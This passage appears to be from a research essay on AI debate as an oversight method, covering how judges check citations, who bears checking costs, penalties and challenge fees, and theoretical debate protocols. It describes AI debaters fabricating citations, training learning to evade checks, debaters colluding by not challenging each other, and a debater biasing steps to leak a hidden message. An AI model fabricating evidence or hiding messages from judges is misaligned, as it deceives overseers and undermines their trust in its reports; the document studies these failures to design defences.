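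Research on news headlines tests more directly how a label on one item affects the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Some people apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign of approval. Of those in the warning group who were asked about this, 21.5% said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines.

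The effect was larger in a second experiment, which put a bold "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. Participants said they would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% when no headlines had stamps. The effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE". Participants were then less willing to share unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps, presumably because they could see that nobody had vouched for them.

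This result doesn't support the claim that a "verified" mark always spreads trust to other items. But headlines come from many sources, while one side's citations all come from the same debater. A judge may treat one good citation as evidence that the debater is reliable. That is reasonable to a small degree, but it could lead to the mistake the 8B judge made. In Khan and colleagues' Tangier debate, the judge likewise took a highlighted quotation as a reason to believe what the debater said about its speaker. None of the headline experiments linked items in this way.

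Studies of labels on AI-generated images found similar effects on unlabelled items:

- Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with AI-generated or altered images. Labels on three of these images made people slightly more likely to think that the unlabelled images showed real events. The increase was about one fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect, and it was clear only for authentic images.
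- *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total. Labelling only some AI images again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true.
- *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people who saw labels on some images were more likely to believe false claims accompanied by unlabelled AI images.

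Not every study finds the effect. The review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes one in which fact-check labels didn't change how accurate people thought unlabelled headlines were. The effects that other studies found were usually small. All of these studies tested people reading posts or headlines, not AI judges reading debates.

Even a perfectly rational judge should trust an unflagged citation more if the system flags only the bad ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 citations are fabricated, and a perfect checker examines half of them and flags five. The 95 unflagged citations include the other five fabrications, so the chance that any one of them is fabricated falls from 10% to about 5%. That 5% is an average over 45 checked citations, all of which are real, and 50 unchecked ones, of which 10% are fabricated. Labeling each citation "checked and found", "checked and not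 found" or "not checked" would let the judge tell these two groups apart.

### When the opponent points to the problem

The judges in the invented worlds had to decide what to check, and often chose badly. An opponent that has read the source could direct them to the statement that matters most. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a similar setup with programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A model proposed a solution, and a critic (another copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and solution and had no limit on its checks, so the critic mainly affected where the judge looked.

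The comparison was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. They also read the judges' reasoning to see whether judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
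|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

The critic helped the first three judges, mostly by stopping them from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether these factors or the models' general ability explain the results. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

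Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case where the critic's advice worked. A program had to construct a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total *s*. The program ruled out only totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked out that three points can't produce a total of 3, because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

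In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when *n* was 0. The judge wrote in its table of checks that the program had a special rule for 0, and confidently dismissed the objection. The program had no such rule, and the judge hadn't read the code the critic pointed to.

The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. For the three pairs that improved, verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. Letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect in preliminary tests, much as Khan and colleagues found with human judges. Some theoretical protocols also limit the judge's work. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the opponent picks the disputed claim, and in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge reads only a small part of the transcript.

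For citations, the equivalent would be an objection such as "the study's next sentence says the difference may be due to chance". The judge could open the study and read that sentence, which is much easier than deciding which of 20 references to examine. This is a promising way to use a few checks, but Elasky and colleagues tested code and puzzles, where the judge had everything it needed to test an objection. They also let the critic agree with a good solution. An opponent that must always argue the other side has a reason to object even when every citation is sound, and could use up the judge's checks on a wrong year or a misspelled name.

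## Who should bear the cost of checking?

A debater can write "Harmon and Reyes, 2019" in an instant. To check it, someone has to search for the study, obtain the text and read it. If the rules ignore this difference, a debater can win by citing more than anyone has time to check. AI debaters have no money, so the burden falls on them as lost reward in training, or as words, turns or computing time used up during a debate. The developer pays for the checking in every case, but the rules determine who does it and who has a reason to cite carefully.

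### What a check costs

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of writing whole articles with the cost of checking them. Seven models wrote false or misleading news articles, and a fact-checking agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, checked them. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and an estimated 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok-4.1-Fast, mainly because some models write much more cheaply than others. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. Nearly two thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, so cheaper models alone wouldn't close the gap.

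Paying for a check also didn't always produce an answer. The agent could search only public web pages, and only an expert or someone with unpublished data could have checked some of the claims that articles attributed to real institutions. But checking a single citation should cost less than checking an article, which contains several claims.

*RefVerifier*, a tool that checks citations for peer reviewers, gives a closer estimate. It took a median of 634 seconds per paper, and the median paper had 39 references and about 60 claims, so each claim took roughly 10 seconds. Finding and downloading the sources typically took about two thirds of this time. In a separate test, the tool found the full text of 57.6% of references overall and 35% of those in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy. When the tool reached a verdict, it agreed with a human annotator 71% of the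 time, so people still have to do some of the checking.

Human review can easily become the largest cost. If 2% of references are fabricated, the best independent checkers that Kim and colleagues tested would flag 6 to 10 references for each fabricated one. At ten minutes of review per flag, a person would need 60 to 100 minutes to find one fabrication. A cheap checker can add to the reviewer's work. Some small open-weight models flagged more than 95% of all references, so a person would have had to check nearly everything.

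*From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) compares the problem to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. Likewise, a debater gains nothing from the extra effort of finding sound evidence if the judge can't tell it from citations added for show.

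### Four possible payers

The judge, the opponent, the citing debater or a neutral checker could verify the citations. A neutral checker is a program, model or person with no stake in the verdict, funded as part of the protocol.

| Who checks | Cost of a check | Incentive to check honestly | Effect of a flood of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Highest, especially if the judge is a person who doesn't know the field | Wants the right answer, but may check the wrong citation | The judge runs out of time |
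| Opponent | Moderate, since it reads quickly but has to find the source | Gains by exposing a bad citation, but also by discrediting a good one | The opponent has to do the extra work |
| Citing debater | Lowest, since it should already have the source | Little, unless someone else tests what it supplies | The debater that causes the flood pays for it |
| Neutral checker | Moderate, but it can store results and reuse them | No reason to favour either side | The checking budget runs out |

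The citing debater can show that a citation is sound with the least effort, because it has already found the source, which is most of the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a related point about scientific papers, which is that an author sets out an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. If a debater had to attach a copy of its source and mark the relevant passage, the opponent, the judge and any later reader would save time. Kenton and colleagues' ban on unproved references is the extreme version, in which the citing side does all the work.

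A debater can't be trusted to certify its own evidence, so a sensible division of labour is for the debater to supply the text, a neutral program to compare it with an independent copy, and the opponent to look for problems. The judge would then read only the disputed passages.

The opponent is useful because it can choose what to check. In the three successful pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. But that critic was free to agree, unlike an opponent with an assigned side.

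Random checks are especially vulnerable to flooding. Suppose a neutral checker can check only two citations, and a debater includes two invented studies among its citations. If the debater cites ten studies, the checker has a 38% chance of picking at least one invented study. If the debater adds 30 sound but trivial citations, the chance falls to 10%. The protocol can limit the number of citations or increase the number of checks in proportion to them. An opponent that can recognise suspicious citations isn't misled by the padding, but it still has to read all 40.

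### How many checks deter fabrication?

A protocol doesn't have to check everything if the penalty for a fabricated citation is large enough. Suppose a debater gains g if the judge accepts an invented study and loses L if a checker catches it. The protocol checks a random share q of all citations, and each check on an invented study detects it with probability s. The checker therefore catches the study with probability qs, and the debater's average gain is:

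(1 − qs) × g − qs × L = g − qs(g + L)

Fabrication no longer pays when this is negative, which happens when:

q > g / [s(g + L)]

Suppose winning a debate is worth 1. If the invented study raises the debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, g is 0.2. If the penalty equals the value of a win, L is 1. With a check that catches 90% of invented studies, the protocol has to check 0.2 / (0.9 × 1.2), or about 19% of citations, and the debater must not be able to predict which ones.

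Honest debaters also lose from this because checkers make mistakes. If the check wrongly flags 5% of sound citations, an honest debater loses an average of 0.19 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0095 per citation. With 20 citations, it loses 0.19, nearly as much as a dishonest debater gains from one successful fabrication. Training might therefore teach honest debaters to leave out useful evidence.

The formula compares inventing a study with citing nothing. A debater with a real study that is just as persuasive does better to cite it whenever the checker flags fabricated citations more often than sound ones. The penalty therefore matters most for a debater with no good evidence, which will often be the one defending the wrong answer.

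### Small penalties and weak checks

The required share rises quickly if the penalty is small or the check often fails. Every row of the table uses g = 0.2. The last three rows use a false positive rate of 20%, close to the lowest rate among the graders that Leung and colleagues tested for support checks.

| Penalty L | Bad citations the check catches | Good citations it flags | Share to check | Honest debater's loss per citation |
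|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 19% | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 74% | 0.004 |
| 0 | 90% | 5% | Checking everything isn't enough | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 33% | 0.067 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 83% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 15% | 20% | Checking everything isn't enough | 0.2 |

The protocol in the third row only strikes out bad citations. Even if it checks every citation, one in ten fabrications gets through and the debater loses nothing when the others are caught, so the debater still gains by fabricating.

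A small penalty can also arise by accident. If the worst outcome for a debater caught fabricating is losing the debate, one with a 10% chance of winning has only 0.1 to lose, as in the second row. Debaters with weak cases would have the least reason to be honest. In training, developers can avoid this by giving a proven fabricator a lower reward than an ordinary loser.

Weak checks are harder to fix. With q at the threshold and f as the false positive rate, the honest debater's average loss per citation is:

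q × f × L = (f / s) × gL / (g + L)

A larger penalty therefore can't make up for a checker that flags good citations nearly as often as bad ones, but it does allow fewer checks. In his 1968 work on crime and punishment, the economist Gary Becker showed that heavier fines can replace some policing. If L were 5 instead of 1, checking about 4% of citations would be enough. The honest debater's average loss would rise only slightly, from 0.009 to 0.011, but it would come from rare, very large penalties.

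It therefore makes sense to reserve heavy penalties for invented sources, and to apply them only after a second check or a person has confirmed that the source was invented. When a source exists but doesn't support the claim, a protocol could require a correction or impose a small penalty. A small penalty would deter less but also do less damage when the checker is wrong.

### Courts that make the citer pay

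Courts already penalise lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing fake decisions that ChatGPT had generated. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the decisions. When the judge asked for copies, the two lawyers supplied fake texts, also generated by ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and told them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions.

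In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, two law firms were ordered to pay about $31,000 towards the costs that their false citations had caused the other side. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge who handled the dispute and ordered the payment, had found the brief persuasive until he looked up the decisions.

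A California appeals court took a different approach in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, also in 2025. It fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. But it didn't award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side hadn't noticed the fabrications. Under such a rule, the opponent is compensated only if it does the checking.

The later cases show that the publicity around *Mata* didn't deter everyone. One reason is that not everyone makes the deliberate choice that the model above assumes. One of the *Mata* lawyers told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent cases. A penalty can still work if it makes people look up their citations before filing. A debater with search can learn to do the same, but one without search can only learn to cite less, or to leave out references it is likely to have invented.

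### Choosing what to check

Random checks treat every citation alike, but economists have studied when a person with limited resources should check a claim. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered two people who share a risk when only one can observe the outcome and the other can pay to verify it.

In the usual example, a borrower owes 60 and says that the business earned only 20. The lender should inspect the accounts, because a borrower who had earned 100 would have a reason to say the same. If the borrower repays the 60, the lender doesn't need to inspect them. The best contract without random inspections therefore has the lender inspect only when the borrower's report would reduce the payment. Townsend also showed that random inspections can sometimes do better.

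The judge of a debate has most reason to check citations that help the debater who cites them and could change the verdict. If a debater arguing for longer rest for nurses admits that a large study found no effect, the judge has little reason to check. If the debater claims that a study found 40% fewer errors, the judge has more reason to check.

Townsend's result also depends on the lender keeping the promise to inspect. If the threat works, borrowers report honestly and the inspections find nothing, so the lender may be tempted to save money by stopping them. A debate protocol has the same problem. After successful training, most checks will find no fabrication, but if the developer stops checking during further training, fabrication may start to raise a debater's reward again.

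In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a listener who can check only one fact. Suppose a debater's case rests on two studies with strengths x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge should accept the case if x + y is at least 1. The debater knows both strengths and always wants the judge to accept.

If the judge always checks the first study and accepts when its strength is at least 1/2, the verdict is wrong a quarter of the time. If the judge instead lets the debater choose which study to show, but accepts only when that study's strength is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to one in six. The stricter standard is necessary because the debater will always show the stronger study.

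This suggests that a debater could help choose which of its citations to check, as long as the judge holds a citation the debater picked to a higher standard than a random one. The 8B judge in the invented worlds did nearly the opposite, trusting a whole argument after one irrelevant confirmation. But Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the check is accurate, the judge sticks to the rule and there is no opponent.

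### Challenges and loser-pays rules

With an opponent in the debate, the protocol can let it choose what to check. A formal challenge could work as follows:

1. The opponent names one citation and says what is wrong with it.
2. The citing debater supplies the source and the passage it relied on.
3. A neutral checker decides whether the citation stands.
4. If the citation fails, the citing debater pays a penalty. If it stands, the opponent pays a fee.

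Suppose the opponent gains 0.3 from a successful challenge and loses a fee c on a failed one. The opponent then gains on average by challenging whenever the chance of success is above c / (0.3 + c).

If challenges are free, this threshold is zero and the opponent should challenge everything. That wastes time and gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. With a 5% false positive rate, an opponent who challenged all 20 of an honest debater's sound citations would have a 64% chance of getting at least one rejected, and could win that way without any real objection.

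If the fee is too high, false citations go unchecked. At a fee of 0.9, the opponent needs a 75% chance of success for a check to be worthwhile. Even if the check catches 90% of bad citations and flags only 5% of good ones, the opponent would have to be about 82% sure that the citation was bad, so it would not challenge an invented study that it merely found suspicious.

The fee should be high enough to stop the opponent from challenging citations it knows are sound, but low enough that the opponent still challenges those it strongly suspects are bad. The table shows the limits on the fee if the opponent should challenge a citation when it thinks there is a 50% chance that the citation is bad.

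| | Existence check (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | Support check (catches 50%, wrongly flags 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fee that stops challenges to sound citations | 0.016 | 0.075 |
| Highest fee that still allows a challenge at 50% suspicion | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The two limits on the fee are far apart for a good existence check but much closer together for a poor support check. No fee would work if the checker did no better than chance.

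School debating in the United States has a strict version of this rule. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's procedures, when a debater formally accuses the other side of breaking the evidence rules, the judge stops the round and examines the evidence. The accused side loses the round if the accusation is right, and the accuser loses if it is wrong. Because the stakes are equal, an accusation is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to succeed. Debaters can also question evidence informally without risking the round, so they can still raise weaker suspicions. An AI debate could similarly let debaters comment freely on citations but make them risk a penalty when they ask for a ruling.

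### When neither debater objects

A challenge system fails if debaters don't challenge each other's citations. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate, but a fee can change this if it is taken from one debater and not given to the other. Both would then do better on average if neither challenged the other, and training over many debates might teach them not to. Giving the fee to the debater that wins the challenge keeps the game zero-sum and removes this reason to cooperate.

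A shared blind spot is harder to fix. If two copies of one model misread a sleep study in the same way, neither will object, however large the reward. In the earlier example, with g at 0.2 and L at 1, the protocol has to catch at least one in six fabrications to deter them. If the opponent challenges half of them and the checker is right 90% of the time, the protocol catches 45%. If the opponent challenges only one in ten, it catches 9%, which is too few to deter fabrication.

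Random audits can make up the difference. In the second case, auditing about 9% of the unchallenged citations would restore deterrence on average. But training could teach debaters to fabricate citations of the kind the opponent always misses. Only the audits would catch these, so the share to audit would go back up to 19%. The auditor should be a different model with different search tools, or a person.

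Audits also show how often the opponent misses bad citations. Without them, a debate with no challenges could mean that every citation was sound or that nobody noticed the bad ones.

### What debate theory asks of each side

Theorists have also worked out how a judge can check a long argument with little effort. They treat the argument as a computation and human judgement as an oracle, meaning something that answers individual questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Their results show which participant must do the work the judge avoids.

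| Protocol | The debater making the argument | The opponent | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination | Writes out every step | Finds one wrong step | Checks that step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Breaks the claim into smaller claims | Estimates how likely each one is to be true | Checks one small claim at the end |
| Sensitive debate | Breaks the claim into smaller claims and says which are true | Picks one at random, or shows that the argument depends too much on a few of them | Checks one small claim per run, over several runs |
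| Debate with a drift challenge | Writes out every step without a persistent bias | Objects to a single step or a pattern | Checks the step or the whole pattern |

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) comes closest to the challenge system described above. One debater writes out a complete argument, and the other names a step and the earlier steps it depends on. The judge checks only whether that step follows. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is slightly faster than the length of the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side can win even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

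One example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Debater A searches the literature and records why it includes or excludes each study, along with the relevant text. Suppose A excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If debater B objects, the protocol asks human raters about that study alone, and A wins if their answers are close enough to A's estimate. The judge doesn't need anyone to review the rest of the literature.

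This version, in which people's answers can vary, also requires that small changes in those answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If a small change in any answer can change the probability of the conclusion by at most K times as much, the number of human answers needed grows with K², not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, checking one disputed step takes about 20 million answers even when K is 1. The theorem shows how the number of answers grows, but a practical protocol would need far fewer.

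*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge may have to read very little when the answers are fixed. For a computation with a million steps, the judge needs about 23 bits of information. About 20 of them identify the disputed step, and the other three give its claimed result and two inputs. But this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the error. In both protocols, if a debater cites a large number of sources, the opponent has to check them.

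The opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Theorists call such an argument obfuscated. For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, split all the smaller numbers into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater can work out which. Similarly, an opponent might know that a drug doesn't work but be unable to tell which of 200 citations in its favour is misleading.

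*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by not requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The debater making the argument, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats until the judge can check a claim directly. If one of q claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover then has little to gain, because it can't find an estimate that is far from the truth.

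An honest prover has to find an argument that still holds if a few pieces of evidence are wrong. If no such argument is available, the protocol rejects a true claim. The estimator's work can also be very large, because the proven bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each stage. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so a long list of citations would have to go through many small stages. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined the stability of an argument incorrectly.

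*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks instead. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a question are sound and support it, and a debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be bad, so an opponent who checks one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one. If the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad one reverses the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

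The protocol therefore lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. An argument that needs all of its 20 citations to be right has a ρ of 20. If the debate goes through d levels of smaller claims, each run has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false claim, so with two levels and a ρ of 4 the chance is at least 1 in 16. Repeating the debate raises that chance. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement only as an oracle.

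Honesty is each side's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other does. But in prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

The example also fits the deterrence model, where the earlier values of g and L mean the protocol has to catch a false claim at least one time in six. One random check that is right 90% of the time would catch the debater with 66 papers about 22% of the time, which is enough. If the claim decided the whole debate, g would be 1 and the protocol would need three such checks.

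But the debaters must first agree on the 99 papers. If one debater could leave contrary studies off the list, every paper on it might pass its check and the conclusion could still be wrong. The protocol requires that a person can easily see whether the smaller claims would settle the larger one. With scientific literature, that person would have to know whether the list is complete, which is hard to know and is also why selective citation is so hard to catch.

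*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies a related problem in doubly-efficient debate. A debater can win honestly and still use its choice of evidence to promote something else. For example, it might prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. In the mathematical version, the debater shifts each probability estimate slightly in the same direction. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, but over many steps the shifts together reveal more and more about a hidden message.

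The proposed remedy is a drift challenge, in which the opponent objects to a persistent bias across several steps. Checking a run of W steps can reveal a bias about √W times smaller than checking one step can, so with 100 steps the judge can detect a bias a tenth as large but has to examine 100 judgements. In the case analysed, an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a large enough persistent bias wins less than 1% of the time.

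A similar rule for citations would let the opponent challenge a pattern. For example, a debater might cite eight small studies that favour longer rest for nurses and leave out three larger ones that found no effect. Each of the eight citations could be accurate, so challenging them one by one would achieve nothing. To rule on the pattern, the checker would have to read all 11 studies and decide whether leaving out the larger ones was misleading.
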